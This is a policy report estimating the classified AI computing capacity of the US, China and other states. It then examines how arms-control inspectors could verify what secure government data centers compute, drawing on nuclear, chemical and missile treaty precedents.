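A commercial data center on federal land leaves more records than a classified one. The Air Force promises to complete the federally required environmental reviews before it signs a lease, and the Army Corps of Engineers will handle the Army's reviews. These reviews normally describe a project's buildings, water use and power supply.

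Paducah should be especially well documented. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement, and redevelopment requires input from a citizens' advisory board. The plant is also a Superfund site, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous contamination, produces its own public records.

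On-site power plants could make the records less useful. Outsiders often learn a project's size from its connection to the public grid, but a data center that generates its own electricity may not need a large new connection. Gas turbines usually need air-pollution permits, but these give the power plant's capacity, not the computers' consumption. At Paducah and Savannah River, the developers plan more generation than the data centers need, so capacity could far exceed consumption. Companies can also withhold commercially sensitive details, which may well include the number of chips.

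### Planned capacity and the government's own fleet

The weapons laboratories' known classified machines total about 47,000 H100e, or at most 95,000 including the NSA's. The table shows what the planned private sites could support, along with the government's own plans at Los Alamos.

| Site | Power | H100-generation chips | At the best efficiency projected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 10 GW | 7.7 million H100e | 18.5 million |
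| Paducah | 1.8 GW | 1.4 million H100e | 3.3 million |
| Savannah River | 1 GW | 770,000 H100e | 1.9 million |
| Smallest project the Air Force would accept | 100 MW | 77,000 H100e | 185,000 |
| Los Alamos's own computing, early 2030s | 160 MW | 123,000 H100e | 296,000 |

Even the smallest eligible Air Force project would have more AI capacity than the known classified computers of all three weapons laboratories. Savannah River could match them with about 6% of its planned power. Paducah is due to be finished in 2031, when chips will probably be more efficient than any in the table, but the government's computers will have improved by then too.

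The Ohio figure is the most doubtful, because ten gigawatts is nine times the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle data center and OpenAI's lease was still under negotiation in July. Paducah and Savannah River alone would support about 2.2 million H100e, 23 times the highest estimate for the classified fleet.

Los Alamos told the Energy Department that its supercomputing and AI work, not all of it classified, would need up to 70 MW by 2027 and 160 MW by the early 2030s. The laboratory also considered hosting a commercial data center on about 40 acres, but without new sources of power the site would have been limited to 100 MW for all its computing. The data center would have had to share that with the laboratory's supercomputers, and outsiders could not have told from the site's electricity supply how much each was using.

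### Why federal land, and who objects

Electricity is the strongest reason for using the old enrichment plants. Enriching uranium took so much power that the government designed Paducah for up to 3 GW and Portsmouth for 2.2 GW. Brookfield says Paducah's existing transmission lines, water supply, fiber connections and roads will significantly shorten the time to start work. The Ohio project would still need more than four times the power Portsmouth was designed for.

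The Energy Department also hoped that federal land would be faster to develop, but Paducah's completion date is four years after the department's original target for opening the first sites. Fort Bliss could open much sooner if Carlyle keeps to the Army's schedule.

Security and military need matter more to the armed forces. Driscoll called AI a "strategic asset". A data center with its own power plant could also keep a base running through a blackout. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department promoted the chance to work with a national laboratory. The department's 2025 request asked companies which government data they would find useful for training AI models.

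Residents and environmental groups object mostly to the data centers' demands on power and water. The two counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers in 2026, though these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, based in Knoxville, wants an 18-month national moratorium to give governments time to set rules on pollution, cost, risk and transparency. The Energy Department's only stated reason for turning down the Oak Ridge proposals was its focus on other sites, so it is unclear whether local opposition played a part.

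In response to worries about electricity bills, the Trump administration says the projects will supply their own power and pay for it. This does not address pollution from the gas plants. Some politicians have welcomed the investment. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had lobbied the energy secretary for the Paducah project.

### What this would mean for inspectors

Treaty partners would have little trouble finding these sites or learning who runs them. They would start with far better information than they have about the NSA's Utah center. Developers want customers and investors, so they have reasons to advertise their capacity.

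Federal ownership of the land could make verification easier, because the government could require a company, as a term of its lease, to admit treaty inspectors or install monitoring equipment. On private land, it would need the owner's consent or a new law. Leases for several of the largest projects were still under negotiation in the second half of 2026, so there was time to add such terms. Changing a 50-year lease after it is signed would be harder.

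The position of the fence would greatly affect how easily inspectors could reach a data center. Dugway tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons, and Edwards is home to the B-21 bomber, so the military would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors cross either base, even to visit an ordinary commercial building. A separate entrance would avoid most of that problem without managed access, the special inspection rules that let a host shield its secrets.

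The Army's share of the computing would be harder to inspect. If the Army used its chips for classified work, inspectors might be able to examine most of a data center but not enter some of its halls. The 38,000 H100e in the earlier example could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 87 days at 35% utilization. Putting the Army's chips in a separate building with its own electricity meter would at least let inspectors estimate the maximum number of chips there.

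A large private site could also hide a smaller secret one nearby. Savannah River is the likely location of the classified data center that the Energy Department proposed in 2025. If that center drew 30 MW, analysts might normally identify it in satellite images by its cooling equipment. Beside a 1 GW campus with 2 GW of generators, it would add only 3% to the computing load, and analysts might mistake its coolers for part of the commercial project.

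In a crisis, the government might take over a whole data center. It could try this anywhere in the country, but on a base it would already control the surrounding land and might have a claim on the power. A 1 GW site would give it about eight times the highest estimate for its current classified capacity. Accrediting the building for secret data would take time, but training a model on public text would not require accreditation. The AI company using the chips would know immediately, and its customers would probably notice the loss of service, so the government could hardly keep the takeover secret for long.

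## How much classified AI computing could exist in total

The world's classified computers probably had a combined capacity of about 120,000 H100e in December 2026, with a plausible range of 66,000 to 375,000. Published chip counts account for only about 50,000 of that. A year earlier, OpenAI alone was using almost 15 times the central estimate. The US government has asked Congress for enough money to multiply the world's classified capacity several times.

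Outsiders can estimate a rough upper limit on undisclosed classified AI computing from the supply of AI chips, the electricity at known secure sites, or the size of government budgets, but all three measures have large gaps.

### Chips without a known owner

The broadest inventory of AI chips is Epoch AI's ownership database. Koopmanschap and Barten take three figures from it for the end of 2025: named companies owned 15.7 million, Chinese buyers as a group 1.12 million, and other owners 3.36 million, for a total of 20.2 million. They call these numbers of chips, but the unit is H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100e, or 25% of the world total, which is consistent with the 20.2 million only if that figure is also in H100e. The distinction matters more as chips get faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom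 shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it supplies to Google, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their capacity at 2 million H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten add the Chinese and other holdings to get about 4.5 million H100e without a named owner. They do not explain how further tracing would reduce this to the million or so they treat as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A similar number follows from Epoch AI's description of the other owners, which include smaller cloud companies, government-supported "sovereign AI" projects, businesses that run their own AI, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, had 850 MW of active data centers, which could run about 800,000 H100e if its mix of chips resembled OpenAI's. Sovereign AI projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, or perhaps 1.3 million H100e,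 and companies seem to own most of them. Subtracting both from 3.36 million leaves almost 1.3 million.

This result is fragile because the subtraction may remove some chips twice. The smaller cloud companies run some of the sovereign projects, and the total for named companies may already include CoreWeave. It also leaves out the 1.12 million H100e in China, whose individual owners the database does not name. On less favorable assumptions, 2 to 3 million H100e have no known owner.

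The remainder is also small compared with the likely errors in the total. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors for different chips partly cancel out, but a 5% error in the total would be a million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation.

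The total is also a year old. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13.5 million H100e that year. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, the total would reach about 54 million. If 5% of that had no known owner, the unexplained remainder would be 2.7 million.

### Why the remainder does not limit classified computing

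A government can do secret computing on chips that belong to a well-known company, so it does not need unexplained chips. Epoch AI assigns rented cloud chips to the provider, so the chips in Amazon's Top Secret region count as Amazon's and are among the 15.7 million H100e with a named owner.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 14.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Without Meta, which had 2.3 million H100e but no cloud business, the total is about 12 million. If the other four companies' classified regions held 1% of that, they would have about 120,000 H100e, more than the highest estimate for the US weapons laboratories and the NSA combined.

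The real share is probably lower, since intelligence agencies complained in May 2026 that they lacked modern chips. A share of 0.2%, or 24,000 H100e, seems a reasonable central guess, and 0.05%, or 6,000 H100e, a low one. No cloud company has published a figure that would confirm or rule out any of these estimates.

The database also does not track who owns individual chips. Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, and Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's 2025 share from about 11% to about 13% because Meta's spending had grown so fast. An error of one percentage point would be easy to make and hard to notice, and it would equal 130,000 of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by then, or three times the capacity of El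 Capitan.

Knowing the owner does not reveal the location, either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total.

The database covers only chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and goes back only to 2022. It leaves out ordinary processors and the custom chips of Microsoft and Meta, though Epoch AI notes that those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. The Chinese total includes Huawei's chips but not Hygon's accelerators or the processors in Tianhe-3, New Sunway and LineShine. These omissions matter more for China than for the United States, because the five big Chinese systems that mostly use such omitted chips have 41,000 to 82,000 H100e.

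### Electricity at the known sites

Public figures exist for the power supply to large computers at three secure American sites: 85 MW in Livermore's main hall, 65 MW at the NSA's Utah center and 60 MW at its Fort Meade center. The total is 210 MW, although Livermore's 85 MW also supplies unclassified machines.

How much computing the available power could support depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. A GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 system needs 2.09 kilowatts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The three sites could therefore run about 145,000 H100e using H100s or 254,000 using GB200s. At the best efficiency projected for 2026, they could run 389,000. An agency that replaced H100s with GB200s could increase its computing capacity by three-quarters without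 using more electricity.

Actual capacity at these sites is much lower, because the NSA also needs power for storage and other work, and Livermore has not filled its hall. A midrange guess for the NSA is 24,000 H100e, within a plausible range of 10,000 to 48,000. If the chips were H100s, 24,000 of them would use a little over a quarter of the power at the NSA's two centers.

The 210 MW limit covers only publicly known buildings with published figures. It excludes existing classified cloud regions, the NSA's San Antonio campus and every Chinese military site. The computing center planned at Oak Ridge would add 70 to 100 MW. Amazon's planned expansion for the US government would add nearly 1,300 MW, about six times the 210 MW limit, though part of it will be unclassified.

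### What the budgets could buy

The US government publishes its total intelligence budget but very little about how it divides the money. The total was $106.3 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If agencies had spent 1% of that amount on AI data centers in each of three years, they could have bought 64,000 to 91,000 H100e at $35,000 to $50,000 each, or 319,000 to 456,000 if they had spent 5% a year.

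The lower share is more plausible. In 2026 the administration had to redirect $800 million, less than 1% of a year's intelligence budget, from other programs to get the agencies some chips quickly. Agencies that had been spending $5 billion a year on AI hardware would hardly have needed that money so urgently.

Military budgets are too large to set a useful upper limit on classified AI computing. One percent of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request for fiscal 2027 would buy 290,000 to 414,000 H100e, and an outsider could not easily spot 1% in a budget with so many secret lines. The secret $2.4 billion request for "AI-enabled deterrence" alone could buy up to 69,000 H100e if all of it went to hardware. China's official defense budget was about $250 billion in 2025. One percent of that would buy 36,000 to 48,000 H100e if the armed forces had to pay smugglers' prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times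 the manufacturer's.

Even if the amount spent were known, it could buy more computing than these prices imply. El Capitan cost about $13,600 per H100e. At that price, 1% of the US intelligence budget for three years would buy about 234,000 H100e, rather than 64,000 to 91,000.

Agencies can also rent computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100e in 2024. At that rate, $1 billion would rent about 58,000 H100e for a year, twice as many as it would buy. Renting in a classified cloud region would cost more, but the spending might appear in a budget as a service contract rather than a purchase of computers.

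### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 15 times El Capitan's capacity. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not the foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent, usually legally.

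Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and news investigations into chips that left the legal supply chain. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equivalent to about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting implied that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported, a gap Epoch AI counts as about 111,000 H100e.

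The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators had found about 25% of the smuggled computing, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their median estimate was 530,000 H100e. The same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%.

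The second estimate starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Journalists found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of annual sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a dealer. The resulting median was 700,000 H100e, higher than the first estimate's.

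The two methods give fairly similar results, but they are not fully independent because they share some cases. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) describes a model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist with a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were recent models.

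Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs data can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

Smuggling may also account for much of the unexplained remainder in the ownership database. Nvidia's sales figures include chips that were sold to server makers and foreign cloud companies and later diverted to China, so most of the 660,000 smuggled H100e are probably counted among the 3.36 million attributed to "other" owners. If so, many of the unexplained chips are in Chinese commercial data centers, not in secret government ones.

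### How many the Chinese armed forces might have

Most evidence about smuggling concerns sellers and middlemen, and it shows little about who ended up with the chips. The buyers journalists have described tend to be companies. One of the largest orders, for $120 million, came from an electrical appliance maker. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Public military tenders have involved similarly small numbers of chips.

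These small purchases don't rule out a large military cluster. The armed forces would need only 7% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate to match El Capitan. A contractor could buy them from ordinary dealers without a public tender.

The armed forces could also buy chips that were not smuggled. Chinese customers obtained 1.12 million H100e legally or from Huawei, which together with smuggled chips gives China a total of about 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate from customs records provides a rough check. It puts China's share of the world's AI computing since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made there, which would be about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

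The table shows how many of these chips the armed forces would have under different assumptions about smuggling and about the military's share.

| Smuggling through 2025 | China's total supply | Military share 0.1% | Military share 1% | Military share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 1.41 million H100e | 1,400 | 14,000 | 71,000 |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.78 million H100e | 1,800 | 18,000 | 89,000 |
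| 1.6 million H100e | 2.72 million H100e | 2,700 | 27,000 | 136,000 |

The estimate depends far more on the military's share than on the amount of smuggling. Moving from the lowest share to the highest multiplies the result by 50, while the full range of smuggling estimates only roughly doubles it. Intelligence about the buyers would therefore do much more than better smuggling estimates to narrow the uncertainty about how much computing China's armed forces have.

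It seems reasonable to guess that about 1% of a country's AI computing is classified. US classified computers have about 95,000 H100e if the central guesses for the NSA and the cloud regions are right. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States, which would be about 14.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the classified share would be roughly 0.7%. The share held by China's armed forces could be larger, since the Chinese government has more control over companies, or smaller, since AI chips are scarcer there.

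These figures stop at the end of 2025, and China has gained more chips since. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. But if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold from about 9 million H100e in 2025, 4% of its 2026 output would still be around 900,000 H100e.

### Adding up the estimates

The next table combines these figures with the estimates for individual machines and programs. The low values for installed capacity rely mainly on documented machines and cautious guesses. The high values allow for hidden purchases and rest on more generous assumptions about how agencies use their buildings. For capacity not yet built, the values show what each plan would provide if carried out in full.

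| Status | Program or country | Low (H100e) | Central (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | US weapons laboratories | 46,000 | 47,000 | 50,000 |
| Installed | NSA | 10,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Installed | US classified cloud regions | 6,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Installed | China | 1,400 | 18,000 | 136,000 |
| Installed | France | 3,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Installed | Britain, Russia and India | under 100 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
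| Installed | Total | 66,000 | 119,000 | 375,000 |
| Funded | Intelligence agencies' redirected $800 million | 9,000 | 16,000 | 25,000 |
| Funded | DISA's $931 million data-center agreement | 0 | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Planned | Mission, Los Alamos | 19,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Planned | Government Computing Facility, Oak Ridge | 54,000 | 97,000 | 205,000 |
| Planned | Classified part of Amazon's expansion | 100,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
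| Requested | AI Arsenal, $29.5 billion | 337,000 | 590,000 | 939,000 |
| Requested | Intelligence agencies' $9 billion | 103,000 | 180,000 | 286,000 |

El Capitan accounts for 37% of the central estimate of total installed capacity. France's EXA1-HE and the other machines at the US weapons laboratories bring the documented part to about 50,000 H100e. The rest is inferred from buildings, budgets and market shares. The central figure for Britain, Russia and India assumes that at least one of them has bought a modest AI cluster without announcing it. The high figure assumes that the Russian government got all the servers that came through India and that Britain has a new machine like EXA1-HE.

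The high total is unlikely because every one of these guesses would have to be too low. More than two-thirds of it comes from the US cloud regions and China, for which no chip count or power supply figure is public. The table also leaves out some holders, such as Israel's intelligence services and any computers that the CIA runs itself.

The planned and requested rows should not be added together, because the intelligence agencies might spend much of their $9 billion in data centers that Amazon was already planning to build, and the Pentagon's request may overlap with theirs. Some of the redirected $800 million may already have been spent on chips that belong in the installed total. But even in the low case, AI Arsenal alone would provide almost three times the central estimate for all installed classified computing in the world, so the largest uncertainty about the next few years is whether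 Congress funds it.

### Compared with the leading AI companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading AI developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures use rather than ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips.

| Developer | Computing used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Installed classified computing worldwide, as a share |
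|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 19% |

The OpenAI figure is one of the more reliable estimates. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using Nvidia's sales of each type of chip. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gave almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The estimate for Google DeepMind is less certain because Google does not publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

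In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which implied roughly four times as much computing as a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e, and the central estimate for the world's classified computers would be less than 2% of that. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than 16 times the original price of El Capitan.

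Google DeepMind's current total is harder to estimate. If it tripled in 2026, as the world's stock did in 2025, DeepMind would be using about 4.7 million H100e. Google's supply could support that growth, since the chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone had more capacity than DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. But Google needs many of its chips for cloud customers and other products.

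Comparing whole fleets understates how important classified computing could be. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. A government that already had proven methods could put nearly all of a machine into one run. A cluster of about 18,000 H100s, or 15% of the central estimate for installed classified capacity, could match the training compute of most 2026 Claude models in six months at 35% utilization.

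How the chips are distributed across sites therefore matters as much as the total. El Capitan is the only known classified machine above 18,000 H100e. The NSA could have another if it concentrated its AI chips at Fort Meade, and a single cloud region or Chinese military site could exceed that level in the high cases. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 92,000 H100s six months. No known classified site has that many, but AI Arsenal could reach that number by putting about a quarter of its low-case chips at one location.

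## Whether inspectors could check secure government sites

With the host's cooperation, inspectors could probably confirm how many AI chips a known secure site has. No existing method would let them find out what the chips are computing without exposing secret work. Arms-control treaties offer several ways to check secret sites, but negotiators designed them for missiles, uranium and chemicals, which are easier to count or test than a computation.

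### What satellites can find

The estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW rests on one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a classifier, a program meant to distinguish data centers from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample evidently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

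Cooling equipment, the main clue in satellite images, is a reason to expect a limit of roughly this size. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

El Capitan and the NSA's two big computing centers are well above 10 MW. Venado and France's EXA1-HE are below it, at roughly 3 and 2 MW, and outsiders know about them only because their owners announced them. Other ways of monitoring from outside need more cooperation, because a state can refuse surveillance flights over its territory and only a power company can supply its customers' electricity records.

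Finding a building also doesn't reveal what happens inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate a commercial site's chips from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, but they would have far fewer documents for a secret site. Measuring electricity use would not settle the matter either, because simulations can draw as much power as AI training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

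Classifiers that also use data from inside the computer do better. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using network traffic and the activity of each chip's cores and memory. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such a classifier against a government that disguises a training run.

### Nuclear safeguards and the national-security exclusion

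The United States lets foreign inspectors into some of its nuclear facilities but reserves the right to keep them out of others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The United States volunteered to accept them, largely to reassure countries without nuclear weapons that inspections would not put their own industries at a disadvantage.

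Under the US agreement, in force since 1980, the government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The list leaves out facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides which facilities those are. A protocol that took effect in 2009 gave the agency access to more places and information but kept the exclusion. It also lets the United States use managed access to protect secrets at sites inspectors visit.

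Inspectors can be kept out of one part of a site and still check another. In 1994 the IAEA began inspecting surplus highly enriched uranium at Y-12, the plant in Oak Ridge that makes uranium parts for warheads. Inspectors could check the surplus material without seeing the weapons work nearby.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it much harder for the host to refuse. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host must bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. While they wait to enter, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

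Once inspectors are inside, the host can limit the inspection through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, restrict chemical analysis to the substances in question, or have the inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. If the host does not give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

The permitted measures include covering computers and logging them off. This barely hinders a search for nerve agents, but in an AI inspection the computers are the evidence. The time limits are also too long. In 108 hours, El Capitan could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilization, six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Chemical weapons can leave traces in soil and pipes, but staff could remove a finished model by copying it to a portable drive and erasing the original.

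The convention's record gives little indication of whether a government would open a secret site, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. The US law that implements the convention lets the president refuse such an inspection on national-security grounds, a right the convention itself does not grant.

### Monitoring under the US-Soviet missile treaties

American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile plants without going inside. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they could watch the perimeter of a designated plant around the clock for up to 13 years. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

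The later strategic arms treaties opened working missile bases to inspectors. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, but the host could cover each warhead to hide its design.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures by the strongest nuclear verification systems, though weaker early versions did fail. IAEA inspections at first focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including in Iraq, which came close to building a weapon. Baker also notes that all the strongest systems grew out of more limited ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

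### What the AI proposals say about military computers

Baker and colleagues do not exempt armed forces from their framework. They want verifiers to confirm both AI and non-AI uses of AI chips, and the non-AI uses would include weapons simulations. They list restrictions on military models as a possible treaty rule. To protect secrets, they favor technology that would reveal almost nothing to the verifier except whether a computation complied, but they warn that methods based on chips and network monitors can probably be circumvented until research advances. They deliberately leave open which organization would do the checking, which would matter a great deal to a weapons laboratory.

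In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. They judge that rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in each data center, plus a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential tests. A nuclear-weapons program would presumably resist sending its code to that separate data center, however good the encryption.

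Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains lighter rules for sensitive sites, but it doesn't define "sensitive" or set a minimum level of access. It also requires operators to switch off AI chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are used. Applied literally, this requirement could shut down El Capitan, the main US computer for weapons simulation.

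The draft is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans to train models on classified data. It would require American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present at any training run above 10²² FLOP and to approve it in writing. International staff would get supervised access to the training data. According to the draft's commentary, some of that data is expected to be classified, and access logs and rules against disclosure are meant to protect it.

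Under the draft, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own laboratories. The Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and the two countries would be its initial members. The host of an approved inspection must grant access within 24 hours, which is much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Counting the chips

A chip count would reveal little at Livermore but more at the NSA, whose computing capacity is secret. Inspectors could count the processors in randomly selected racks while the host covered anything else that might be sensitive.

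A count would miss any undeclared work on the declared chips. It would also go out of date unless inspectors could monitor deliveries. Perimeter monitoring worked for missiles because they need large vehicles, but workers could bring in the parts for 30 racks of AI chips, enough to nearly match Mission, in ordinary packages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using security cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. An intelligence agency might accept a camera at a loading dock, but it would be unlikely to accept one inside a computer hall.

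### Measuring power and network traffic

Power and network meters would show inspectors how heavily a machine was working, but the same information would be useful to a spy. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that such data could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. A rival could also store the data and analyze it later with better AI. At a weapons laboratory, a sudden rise in activity might indicate a problem with a warhead.

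These measurements would still miss a well-disguised training run, because large simulations and AI training can both occupy thousands of chips for weeks, with constant traffic among them. Even if the classifier remained 95% accurate when a laboratory was trying to cheat, that would not be good enough. If a laboratory ran 1,000 jobs a month, the classifier would misclassify about 50, and the laboratory would have to explain innocent secret jobs to a foreign inspector.

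### Limiting what the machines can do

Inspectors could try to make training impractical instead of watching for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could run finished language models but could not efficiently train a large one together. This setup would suit a classified cloud region used mainly to answer users' questions. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the code or data. However, one group of 128 H100s could still perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in six months, and new training methods that need less communication could let many groups train a model together.

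Slow connections would ruin El Capitan for its main job. A limit on numerical precision, which Scher and colleagues allow for, would do less damage because a machine restricted to double precision could still run most physics codes. El Capitan's peak speed would fall from 43.7 exaflops to 2.79, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than three years instead of 76 days. But the machine could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in four months, and Livermore would lose most of its ability to use AI alongside simulations.

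The restriction would also need a lock that the owner couldn't secretly remove. Ansari cites an estimate that comparable controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

A cap on cluster size is simpler but more disruptive. El Capitan is more than four times as fast as the draft by Miotti and colleagues would permit. Livermore could divide it into five separate machines, but could then no longer run its largest simulations. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a cap on each cluster would not prevent a large training run.

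### Moving AI chips to halls that inspectors can enter

A government could keep its weapons codes in a closed building and move its AI chips to another that inspectors could visit. In a similar way, the IAEA inspected surplus uranium at Y-12 without inspecting warheads. The 1991 START treaty used a similar separation when it barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites.

El Capitan can't be divided this way, because it uses the same chips for simulation and AI. Mission would be easier to divide, since its Starlight section will mainly run AI models. The Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal data centers would be easier still, since they have not been built yet.

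The inspectable hall would still process secret data. Encryption might hide the data from inspectors, but Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat current versions of the chip security it relies on. Inspectors would also miss any chips the government left in the closed building.

### Relying on whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal cheating that no instrument would detect. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where Scher works, argues that a secret network spread over tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that somebody would probably report it. A training run on one classified machine needs far fewer people, all of whom have security clearances and good reason to fear prosecution. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear because it depends on how many people are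 involved and how loyal they are.

Scher and colleagues would ban retaliation against informants, cancel nondisclosure agreements that cover violations, and offer informants and their families asylum. But their draft requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Under the draft, informants' identities would be protected, though in a small team the details of a report could identify its source. The host would also worry that an employee who fled with evidence of an illegal training run might know how to build a warhead.

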